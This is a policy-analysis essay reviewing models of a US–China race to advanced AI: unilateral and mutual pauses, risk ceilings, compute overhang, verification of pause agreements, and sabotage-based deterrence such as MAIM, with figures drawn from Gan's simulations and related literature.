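The AI Futures Project used its estimate to argue that the United States could slow down alone for a while. China might slow down too, and if it came close to overtaking, American companies could speed up again. Weaker American models would also leave Chinese companies less to distil or steal, though the one-year estimate already includes this effect, at least in Gan's version, where the follower needs 12 months because it runs out of things to copy. Better security would be another gain. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign state, so if they raced to very capable AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Even so, the group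 thinks domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so, while Amodei hoped for a year or two.

The formula assumes constant speeds. In a fuller version of Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. This version follows both actors through a "takeoff" from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. To fit the 6 and 12 months, the follower has to get 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and its own research has to run at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. An actor with 1.7% of the leader's compute could reach that pace.

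This looks too low for China if Parrack's nine-to-one ratio in compute is right. In Gan's model, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute, used equally well, would do research at a third of the leader's pace. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would catch up in 9.1 months if it did research at 27% of the leader's pace, and in 7.6 months at 42%. At a third of the leader's pace, it would catch up in between eight and nine months instead of twelve.

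If the follower is keeping pace anyway, slow diffusion therefore means that a leader that stops will lose its lead sooner. A follower that stays six months behind without copying must be doing the work itself, so it would catch up six months after the leader stopped. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives some reason to take this case seriously. It found that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains in language models is proprietary, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

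### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader continues at a lower speed, ν, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ, the level at which the leader adds as much to the gap each month as the follower closes. If ν is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research, the follower never catches up. If ν is less than a, the follower will eventually overtake the leader, unless the leader finishes first.

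In the example with 6 and 12 months, a is about a fifth of the speed at which both actors were moving. The leader could therefore cut its speed by almost 80% without ever losing first place, but its lead would shrink. At half its old speed, the gap settles at 37% of its original size and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to just under 7. At a fifth of its old speed, the leader ends up with hardly any lead and no time to react if the follower finds a way to go faster.

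In the fuller version, a leader at full speed spends half of its compute on making models more capable, but it needs to spend only 0.86% to stay ahead indefinitely. This low figure again depends on the follower being very weak at research. For a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute, the same formula gives 5.6%.

### Domestic rules when the follower keeps racing

Most AI safety rules barely slow developers. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that disclosure and testing laws like those of California and New York add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of rules might add another 1%. It equates America's tenfold advantage in compute to a lead of one to two years. By these estimates, a 2% increase in training costs would shorten the lead by less than a week.

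The AI Futures Project's proposals would slow companies far more. It set out four options:

- Under a temporary pause, companies stop improving their models and could, for example, use all their compute to serve customers.
- Compute floors reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- A research lag lets companies use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
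- A risk ceiling caps the danger that each company may create, for example at a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group considers a risk ceiling the best of these options if a government can run it competently. In its worked example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the ceiling lowers that to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

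Gan tested versions of these rules, assuming a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. In the model, danger builds up with every month a capable AI is in use and every step to a stronger one. Safety research reduces the danger from all later models. When only the leader's own AI is counted, a risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a research lag lowers it to 68%. Gan then added a follower that starts six months behind, never slows down and learns about safety half as fast as a leader at full speed.

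The table gives the chance that either actor causes a catastrophe. In one column, all danger is assumed to end when the first actor completes the takeoff, and in the other, it is assumed to last until both have.

| What the leader does | Shortest catch-up time along the way | Catastrophe, if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
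| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 0 | 29% | 94% |
| Keeps to compute floors, with 5% for capability | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| Races, but moves compute from customers to safety (25% in all) | 9.9 months | 57% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months with all compute serving customers | Overtaken | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps to a research lag | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps to a risk ceiling | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

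The ceiling and the lag reduce the leader's own risk but raise total risk, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, and two highly capable projects, one with poor safety, run at the same time for months. Under the ceiling, the chance of a catastrophe caused by the follower rises from 13% to 47%. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole takeoff, so more of it occurs while both sides' AI is still fairly weak.

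The AI Futures Project prefers the ceiling because it puts most of the delay late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with safety research. That timing is also why the ceiling does badly in Gan's basic model, which leaves out the help from smarter AI by assuming that a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), drops this assumption in some of its ten versions of how safety research works. In that paper, the effect of a ceiling on a single laboratory without a rival ranges from raising the risk by 24 percentage points to lowering it by 74.

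The AI Futures Project also noted that more time at lower capability levels may be better if companies can't prevent theft and distillation. It would relax the ceiling if China sped up, whereas Gan's leader sticks to its rule whatever the follower does. The 97% therefore results from a rigid ceiling and a reckless rival, but it is still a good reason to test any domestic rule with a follower in the model. Without a rival, and with safety spending at its normal 5%, Gan's leader would do best to put only 0.06% of its compute into capability research, for a 6% risk. With a rival, it would lose first place after about 14 months at that share. The best share that keeps it in front is 2.5%, which raises the risk to 57%.

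The safest option in the third column is a 12-month pause that uses up the whole lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate, describes a similar "surgical pause", in which the leader waits until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stops for almost as long as its lead allows. In Gan's model, the leader loses little in the long run by pausing for 12 months. Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy, and the leader's research is more than seven times as fast, so the leader pulls away again. A leader whose rival was nearly as good at research could not count on regaining its lead.

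### Whether the first arrival ends the danger

The danger ends with the first arrival only if the winner stops the other side's project or makes it harmless, for example with defences built by its own AI. Gan calls it a substantive assumption that this will happen, and most of the benefit of a lead depends on it. If the danger from the follower continues until it has also finished, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk from 99% to 94%, compared with 80% to 29% if the danger ends with the first arrival.

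Which rule is safer also depends on whether the first arrival ends the danger. If it does, then under compute floors, putting 5% of compute into capability research is safer than putting in 0.85% (a 41% risk of disaster against 67%), because the follower has less time to cause a disaster. If the danger continues, 0.85% is safer (67% against 86%), partly because everyone has more time to learn about safety.

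In that second case, the follower's safety matters more than the size of the lead. If the follower learned about safety as fast as a leader working at full speed, the risk with a 12-month pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. A leader that expects not to be able to stop its rival's project should therefore want its safety research to spread, even while it protects the rest of its work.

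The numbers also depend on a fast takeoff. When Gan doubled the takeoff to 36 months, the best unilateral pause left a 49% risk, even assuming that the first arrival ends the danger.

### Holding the follower back

Denial can slow the follower's own research, as chip controls do, or slow diffusion, as better security can. In the catch-up formula, a small percentage cut in own research adds that percentage of the raw lead to the catch-up time. The same cut in diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a raw lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, cutting diffusion adds twice as much time as cutting research when the raw lead is 4 months, and half as much when it is 8 months. The AI Futures Project's range is too wide to determine which kind of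 denial works better.

Gan also ran larger changes through the fuller model, again assuming that the first arrival ends the danger.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk if the leader pauses for as long as it can stay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

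Halving diffusion helps most, but it is a much bigger cut than slowing research by a quarter. Relative to their size, the two cuts are about equally effective. Gan doesn't model what either would cost or whether a government could achieve it. Even the largest change gives the leader only three more months, and the leader benefits only if it spends them on safety.

### How efficiency gains reach leader and follower

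Cheaper chips and published algorithms help everyone at once, whereas Gan treats diffusion as a flow from leader to follower. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which each actor gets better performance for the same money. A gain that lets the follower reach last year's frontier therefore also moves the leader past it, so the biggest spender can stay ahead.

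However, the lead shrinks when the leader reaches a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further gains in efficiency hardly improve the best programs, while the rest catch up. Pilz and his co-authors had technical and practical ceilings in mind, but a legal one should work the same way. If an agreement forbids anyone to go beyond the leader's present capability, the leader loses the performance effect while followers keep the access effect, so they could catch up without stealing or distilling anything.

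Leaders may get more out of new methods than followers. One reason is that frontier companies have become more secretive, as Pilz and colleagues point out. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Some methods also work better at large scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers who kept scaling up at the frontier improved their efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands, while small developers' gains from better algorithms were closer to their gains from better hardware.

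If that is right, a common cap on the size of training runs would deprive the leader of both its extra compute and the methods that help only with extra compute. Smaller followers were not benefiting from those methods anyway. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* likewise concluded that nobody is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without rapidly growing compute. A cap would still allow smaller, cheaper models, and the paper concluded that clever methods matter most for making those.

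How soon followers would catch up depends on how much of its progress the leader can keep to itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models built on small budgets eventually approach the frontier if some progress is shared across the field, though secrecy could slow this substantially.

### Compute overhang

Chip production can continue during a pause in AI development. The compute that builds up, called a compute overhang, lets developers advance quickly once the pause ends. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, opponents of a six-month pause argued that it would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump, which would give researchers less chance to find and fix problems in weaker systems first.

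This assumes that developers jump to where they would have been without the pause. They might instead resume at their old rate, in which case the pause delays them by its full length. *Cruxes for overhang*, a LessWrong post, argues that the truth is somewhere in between. A survey on the same site, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, found that large jumps are uncommon. Its best example is the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 while wartime research improved engines. Significant progress resumed only in 1963 and was then extremely fast for two years, but it fell short of the old trend and soon stopped again. AI developers might well move faster than land speed racers did, because they have customers waiting and chips already installed.

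A jump also may not add to the danger. Gan considers a laboratory that pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff and learns nothing about safety in that time. It faces some extra danger while it waits, but its existing AI is still weak. Afterwards it has more compute, so it spends less time in each of the later, more dangerous stages. The pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the laboratory waits with a dangerous model in use. These results assume that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous whether developers take it slowly or quickly. People who worry about overhang think that quick steps are more dangerous, and if the difference is large enough, even the early pause could add risk.

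How a pause changes the gap between leader and follower depends on how fast each one's compute grows during it. If both stocks grow at the same rate, as in Gan's model, the leader keeps the same relative advantage. If the leader is building data centres faster, a pause that allows construction to continue lets it jump further ahead at the end. A follower with a fast-growing chip industry would gain in the same way. This matters more in long pauses. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed, so it has proposed arrangements for destroying compute.

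### When a temporary lead becomes lasting

Gan's takeoff ends when AI surpasses the best human experts. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models what might happen after a similar point, when AI can do any work that people do. Sytsma asks whether an early lead between two economies fades or keeps growing. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have run out. Let x be the gap in the quality of AI and z the gap in how widely each economy uses it:

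rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λ means a gap shrinks by itself, for example because the follower imitates the leader. A positive λₓ means better AI helps build better AI quickly enough for the quality gap to widen by itself. The coefficient β measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how strongly better AI increases use. The gaps in quality and use both close if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ. Otherwise, even a small lead grows.

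A lead can therefore last without recursive self-improvement. If each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.25, βρ is about 0.06, which is larger than 0.04, so the lead grows. Scarce hardware limits this loop but can start another, in which the leader earns more, buys more hardware and uses it to improve its AI.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen coefficients. The two economies converged in 20% to 24% of them, whether the leader's head start was 3 months or 24. Where the gap grew, a longer head start made it bigger. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs in which the leader became a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years rose from 46% to 62% as the head start lengthened.

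These shares should not be read as probabilities, because they depend on the model's assumptions. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so the quality gap was self-reinforcing by assumption in five-eighths of the runs. Those runs made up 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap. The model also assumes that people can control the AI they deploy, which is what a pause is supposed to ensure.

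If leads shrink over time, the months a leader gives up in a pause make little difference in the long run. If leads grow, a leader that stays even slightly ahead still wins, but one that falls behind could lose for good. In that case, a pause that uses up the entire lead is much riskier than in Gan's model, where the leader can pull away again.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A moderately strong set of measures against the leader's chips, investment and learning prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of runs with it. Such measures leave λₓ largely unchanged. A mutual limit on using AI in AI research would act on λₓ directly and could make a lasting lead temporary again, so the follower would have more reason than the leader to sign one.

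## Models of mutual limits: cheating, monitoring and response

A mutual limit holds only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. But letting a rival inspect can itself be dangerous, which may be the main reason countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

### What inspectors see besides compliance

Arming is expensive, and rivals could save the money by negotiating the same balance of power that an arms race would leave them with. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states fail to do this because the inspections that would settle fears of secret cheating would also reveal information that would help the other side in a war. The usual explanation is the fear of cheating itself.

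In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ, which rises as the state opens up to inspection. Leaving out discounting, the state can be trusted to keep to a deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λB − k

S is the most that the deal can offer a party over having no deal, B is what that party would gain by arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 5, B is 20 and k is 0.5, the watcher needs at least a 22% chance of detecting a secret programme that has a 10% chance of success per period. If the programme's chance of success is 20%, the watcher needs about a 63% chance of detecting it.

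But the same openness may show the monitoring state where to attack or how to out-arm the other. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by using that knowledge than by honouring the deal, so the other state won't open up that far. A deal is possible only if this upper limit on τ is above the lower one. If inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, even if the gains from cheating were enormous and the response was slow. With perfect monitoring, cheating would leave both sides no worse off than if they had never made a deal, and both would save the cost of arming until one of them cheated.

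Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so anyone inspecting it would learn how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

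The trade-off can ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the designs of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide its incompetence. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book, argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

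The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off blocked some agreements in each arms race, but it did not necessarily cause all the spending. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

### Whether openness costs the leader or the follower more

How much AI inspections would give away probably depends on what the inspectors look at. If they read training code or question researchers, they learn how the models work, and the leader has more of this knowledge to lose. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that little separates spying to check a rival's progress from stealing secrets to get ahead. Leaked methods would also help the follower catch up faster, so inspections meant to prevent cheating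 during a pause could make cheating easier.

Inspectors who count chips learn much less about methods, but they do learn the data centres' locations and computing capacity. A follower may not want a stronger rival to know either. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do more harm to a state that controls its press and uses the same sites for other secret work, because inspectors would learn more that isn't already public. Arnold points out that leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the government, while security at American laboratories is so lax that China can already learn a lot about them.

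By this reasoning, China would lose more from openness about compute, and the United States would lose more from openness about research. Similarly, during the Cold War, the more open United States favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, so they have less to hide.

A limit on compute should also need less intrusive inspections than a limit on research methods. Coe and Vaynman similarly contrast producing fissile material, which takes a few large plants, with turning it into weapons, which can happen quickly at many military bases. Data centres resemble the plants, but unlike warships, they look the same whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Interwar governments had the same problem with aircraft factories. They could have made cheating on limits to mechanised forces easier to spot by banning civilian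 vehicles too, but this would have badly hurt their economies. A cap on all large data centres would involve a similar trade-off.

### The price of deterring a breakout

In Gan's model of a pause agreement, the only cost of monitoring is money, because the model leaves out the risk that monitoring exposes sensitive information. Gan offers the model as a test for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

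Both countries stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. Either could then attempt a breakout, a secret advance beyond the agreed limit. The other country's response window is the time it has to detect and respond to the breakout before the cheating country benefits.

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4. They split control equally if both pause or both race to develop AI. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

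| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The country advances and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries end up with 1.0 each instead of 2.5.

With monitoring, a rival that detects a breakout in time restarts its own programme, and both sides get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because waiting would give the rival only 0.6. If the rival doesn't detect the breakout in time, the cheater gets 3.2. Complying gives 2.5, so cheating offers no advantage once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

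In Gan's model, monitors find a breakout at a steady rate of m per month, so their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For a 32% chance, mw has to be at least 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, at which rate monitors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. At that rate, monitors need 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, to have a 32% chance of finding a breakout. If the actual window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

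A 32% chance of detection deters a government that cares only about its average payoff, but a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, they would catch only about half of the breakouts that began at the start of the pause. A government that thinks losing would be permanent might not accept those odds. An affordable agreement can also fail if each side expects the other to cheat, because racing by both remains an equilibrium after they sign.

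### Why the time to respond runs out

If the follower secretly advances during a pause, the leader has to respond before the follower catches up. The response window is the follower's catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart. At the beginning of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, as in Gan's catch-up model.

During the pause, both countries' models stay as they are, so the visible gap doesn't change. But their compute keeps growing, doubling every six months in the example. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and closes the same gap in less time.

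| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the window falls to 6.89 months. After that, each country would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pay for the monitoring. A fixed inspection standard also becomes too slow as the pause goes on. Finding a breakout within ten months is soon enough at the start, but a follower that breaks out at month 12 needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

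Gan also varied the terms of the example, in which the planned pause lasts 36 months.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
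| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the game ends at month 31.8, because a follower that broke out later could not catch up before the pause was due to end.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In the takeoff simulation, it cuts the risk left after a 36-month pause by 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and both sides willing to pay more for monitoring, so the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months. The change extends the agreement if checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

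The window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped compute growth would keep the window from shrinking. In Gan's model, the AI Futures Project's idea of limiting unused compute would therefore make an agreement less likely to collapse and make any collapse less dangerous.

The game counts being overtaken as a defeat, which is a strong assumption. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes a leader that stays paused for all 36 months, but the leader still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The deadline of month 18.9 therefore matters only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

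### Rivals that are nearly equal

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and catches up in 12 months. If it gets only 41% from diffusion, it catches up in 7.6 months and cooperation ends at month 2.5. If it needs no diffusion to keep pace, it catches up in 6 months, which is already shorter than the critical window, so the agreement can't begin.

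If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to 3.45 months and make an agreement possible, but only for a while.

In Gan's model, the agreement lasts until month 8.0 if the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, and until month 2.5 if it runs at 42%. At a third of the leader's pace, which Parrack's compute figures imply, the agreement would end between those two points, far short of the five years in Plan A.

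Between rivals with the same capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. If any lead is enough to win, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. If winning takes a bigger lead, whether an agreement can hold, and for how long, depends on the size of that lead, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress from the start of the takeoff. An agreement can't begin if a six-month lead is decisive. It can last until month 12.4 if the cheat needs a 12-month lead, and until month 22.8 if the cheat needs an 18-month lead.

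The same problem can arise in the main example, where Gan assumes that the window for catching a breakout by the leader is always 12 months. If the leader's growing compute shortens that window too, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

A clear lead gives more time to respond but may also give the follower less reason to cooperate. Gan assumes each country gets half the strategic control in a race. If the leader would get 55% instead, cooperation ends at month 10.8, and at 60% it ends at month 2.9. The follower's share is also smaller under the agreement, so it gains less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout. Roussel and colleagues found a similar reluctance to join a pause that locks in a large lead.

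### How much safer a mutual pause is

In Gan's takeoff simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the risk of a catastrophe from 80% to 27%, which is hardly better than the 29% when only the leader pauses. Pausing together helps because the pause can last longer than the follower would take to catch up. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3%.

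These figures again assume that the first arrival ends the danger. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is still 79%. A slower takeoff also reduces the benefit of a pause. If takeoff takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the risk after a 36-month mutual pause is 10%, even if the first arrival does end the danger.

Gan assumed the payoffs in the agreement game rather than taking them from the simulation, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race is so dangerous that a leader who discovered a breakout would rather let the follower go ahead than restart. The follower can foresee this, so monitoring doesn't deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough that the leader's threat to restart is believable, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

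If the risk from developing AI at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat to resume racing is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends almost immediately. The threat therefore works best if AI is dangerous enough to make a pause worthwhile but not so dangerous that no country would dare to race.

### Threatening to disable the rival's project

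A country could also respond to a breakout by stopping the other side's programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state bids for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The paper also argues that such threats give states leverage to demand inspections.

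In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that states would have strong reasons to make these threats even if nobody adopted MAIM as a policy. They want rivals to make the threats more predictable by discussing which projects would provoke an attack, agreeing on ways to verify compliance and leaving data centres vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that threatened sabotage could be the default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

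A follower could gain more from threatening to disable the leader's data centres than from promising to resume its own research. In Gan's model, a follower that restarts after the leader breaks out gets half of the strategic control, but a real follower might well lose that race. If it can disable the data centres, it can block the leader's progress without having to match it. Wildeford and Delaney describe this argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, with China as the follower. If China would rather risk a war than be dominated by the United States, the United States has to choose between racing under threat of attack and negotiating a slowdown for both.

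Such a settlement would preserve the balance of power and take away the leader's chance to turn its lead into dominance. A state doesn't need a serious AI programme to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States, as the leader, could resist China's threat by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which could make China hesitate to carry out its threat. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, with commitments to specific responses such as sanctions, and describes the lack of one as a significant gap.

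Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting data centres would take resources away from research and show rivals that the leader was seeking dominance. Successful protection could be worse than a failed attempt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the concern that once projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

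### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened. But AI advances in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which of them should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line and argue that a line doesn't have to be exact. For example, no rival has taken down the US power grid, even though the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

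The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that drawing the line at automated AI research would be too late. Such research might produce superintelligence before a rival could react, and AI already does a growing share of AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that the move from automated research to superintelligence would take months to years, which would leave time to respond. MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which are easier to monitor. That would stop dangerous systems earlier but delay some of AI's benefits, and it would resemble a mutual limit on compute enforced by the threat of sabotage.

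Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that a state can't fully judge a rival's AI progress from its chips and data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A state that relied on counting chips could miss a similar advance, or mistake a new cloud service for a race to superintelligence and attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race with poor visibility has this problem, and that MAIM at least encourages inspections. MIRI considers this argument circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack to get the inspections it needs to know when to attack.

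Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. A delay could still be enough for a follower, though. Stopping the leader for a year would force it into a unilateral pause, and the follower in Gan's main example needs a year. If the leader sabotages the follower in return, both lose time and the gap between them may remain.

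Even sabotage that reliably destroyed projects might not deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on defence. Those effects would slow a determined rival, which is a weaker result than preventing superintelligence.

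*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the comparison with nuclear weapons is so uncertain. In a nuclear standoff, both sides can survive by waiting, because each can retaliate if the other attacks. In a race to human-level general AI, the side that waits expects the winner to dominate it if the winner's AI works, and shares in the disaster if it doesn't. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but say MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, since states would attack before the dangerous system existed. That also gives each side a reason to attack early when it is unsure how much progress the other has made.

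Some researchers want to make states less afraid of coming second. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience and aim to avoid disrupting American progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that tries to show in advance that it would not exploit a decisive advantage. The follower must decide whether to start a preventive war before it knows whether the leader is sincere.

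## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

The players in a race model work out the consequences of every move and expect their rivals to do the same. Real people often don't, so economists have run some of these races in the laboratory. Most of their experiments imitate patent races.

### Whether followers give up

In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, Zizzo (2002) tested the version of Harris and Vickers's race in which luck plays a part. Contrary to the theory, the race did not come closer to a monopoly, with only the leader still investing, as the gap between players widened. Tied players invested more near the end, as the theory implies, but players in general invested more as they progressed, for reasons that remain unexplained. The tied players' late increase may therefore have had little to do with being tied.

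Leaders did better in a later experiment by Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), *Understanding perpetual R&D races*. The races had several prizes and no fixed end, so a player who missed one prize could compete for the next. In most versions, one player tended to gain a lasting lead. AI development resembles these races if each generation of models brings in its own revenue, but it resembles Zizzo's earlier race if everything depends on a single final system.

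According to the theory, small changes in the parameters should have decided whether the two players kept competing or one became entrenched, but the players' strategies changed far less than that. To account for this, the researchers used a version of the theory in which people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. The sharp cutoffs in models of AI races probably need the same correction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms switch from racing to pacing when the hazard crosses a threshold, but some real companies might pace below the threshold and others race above it.

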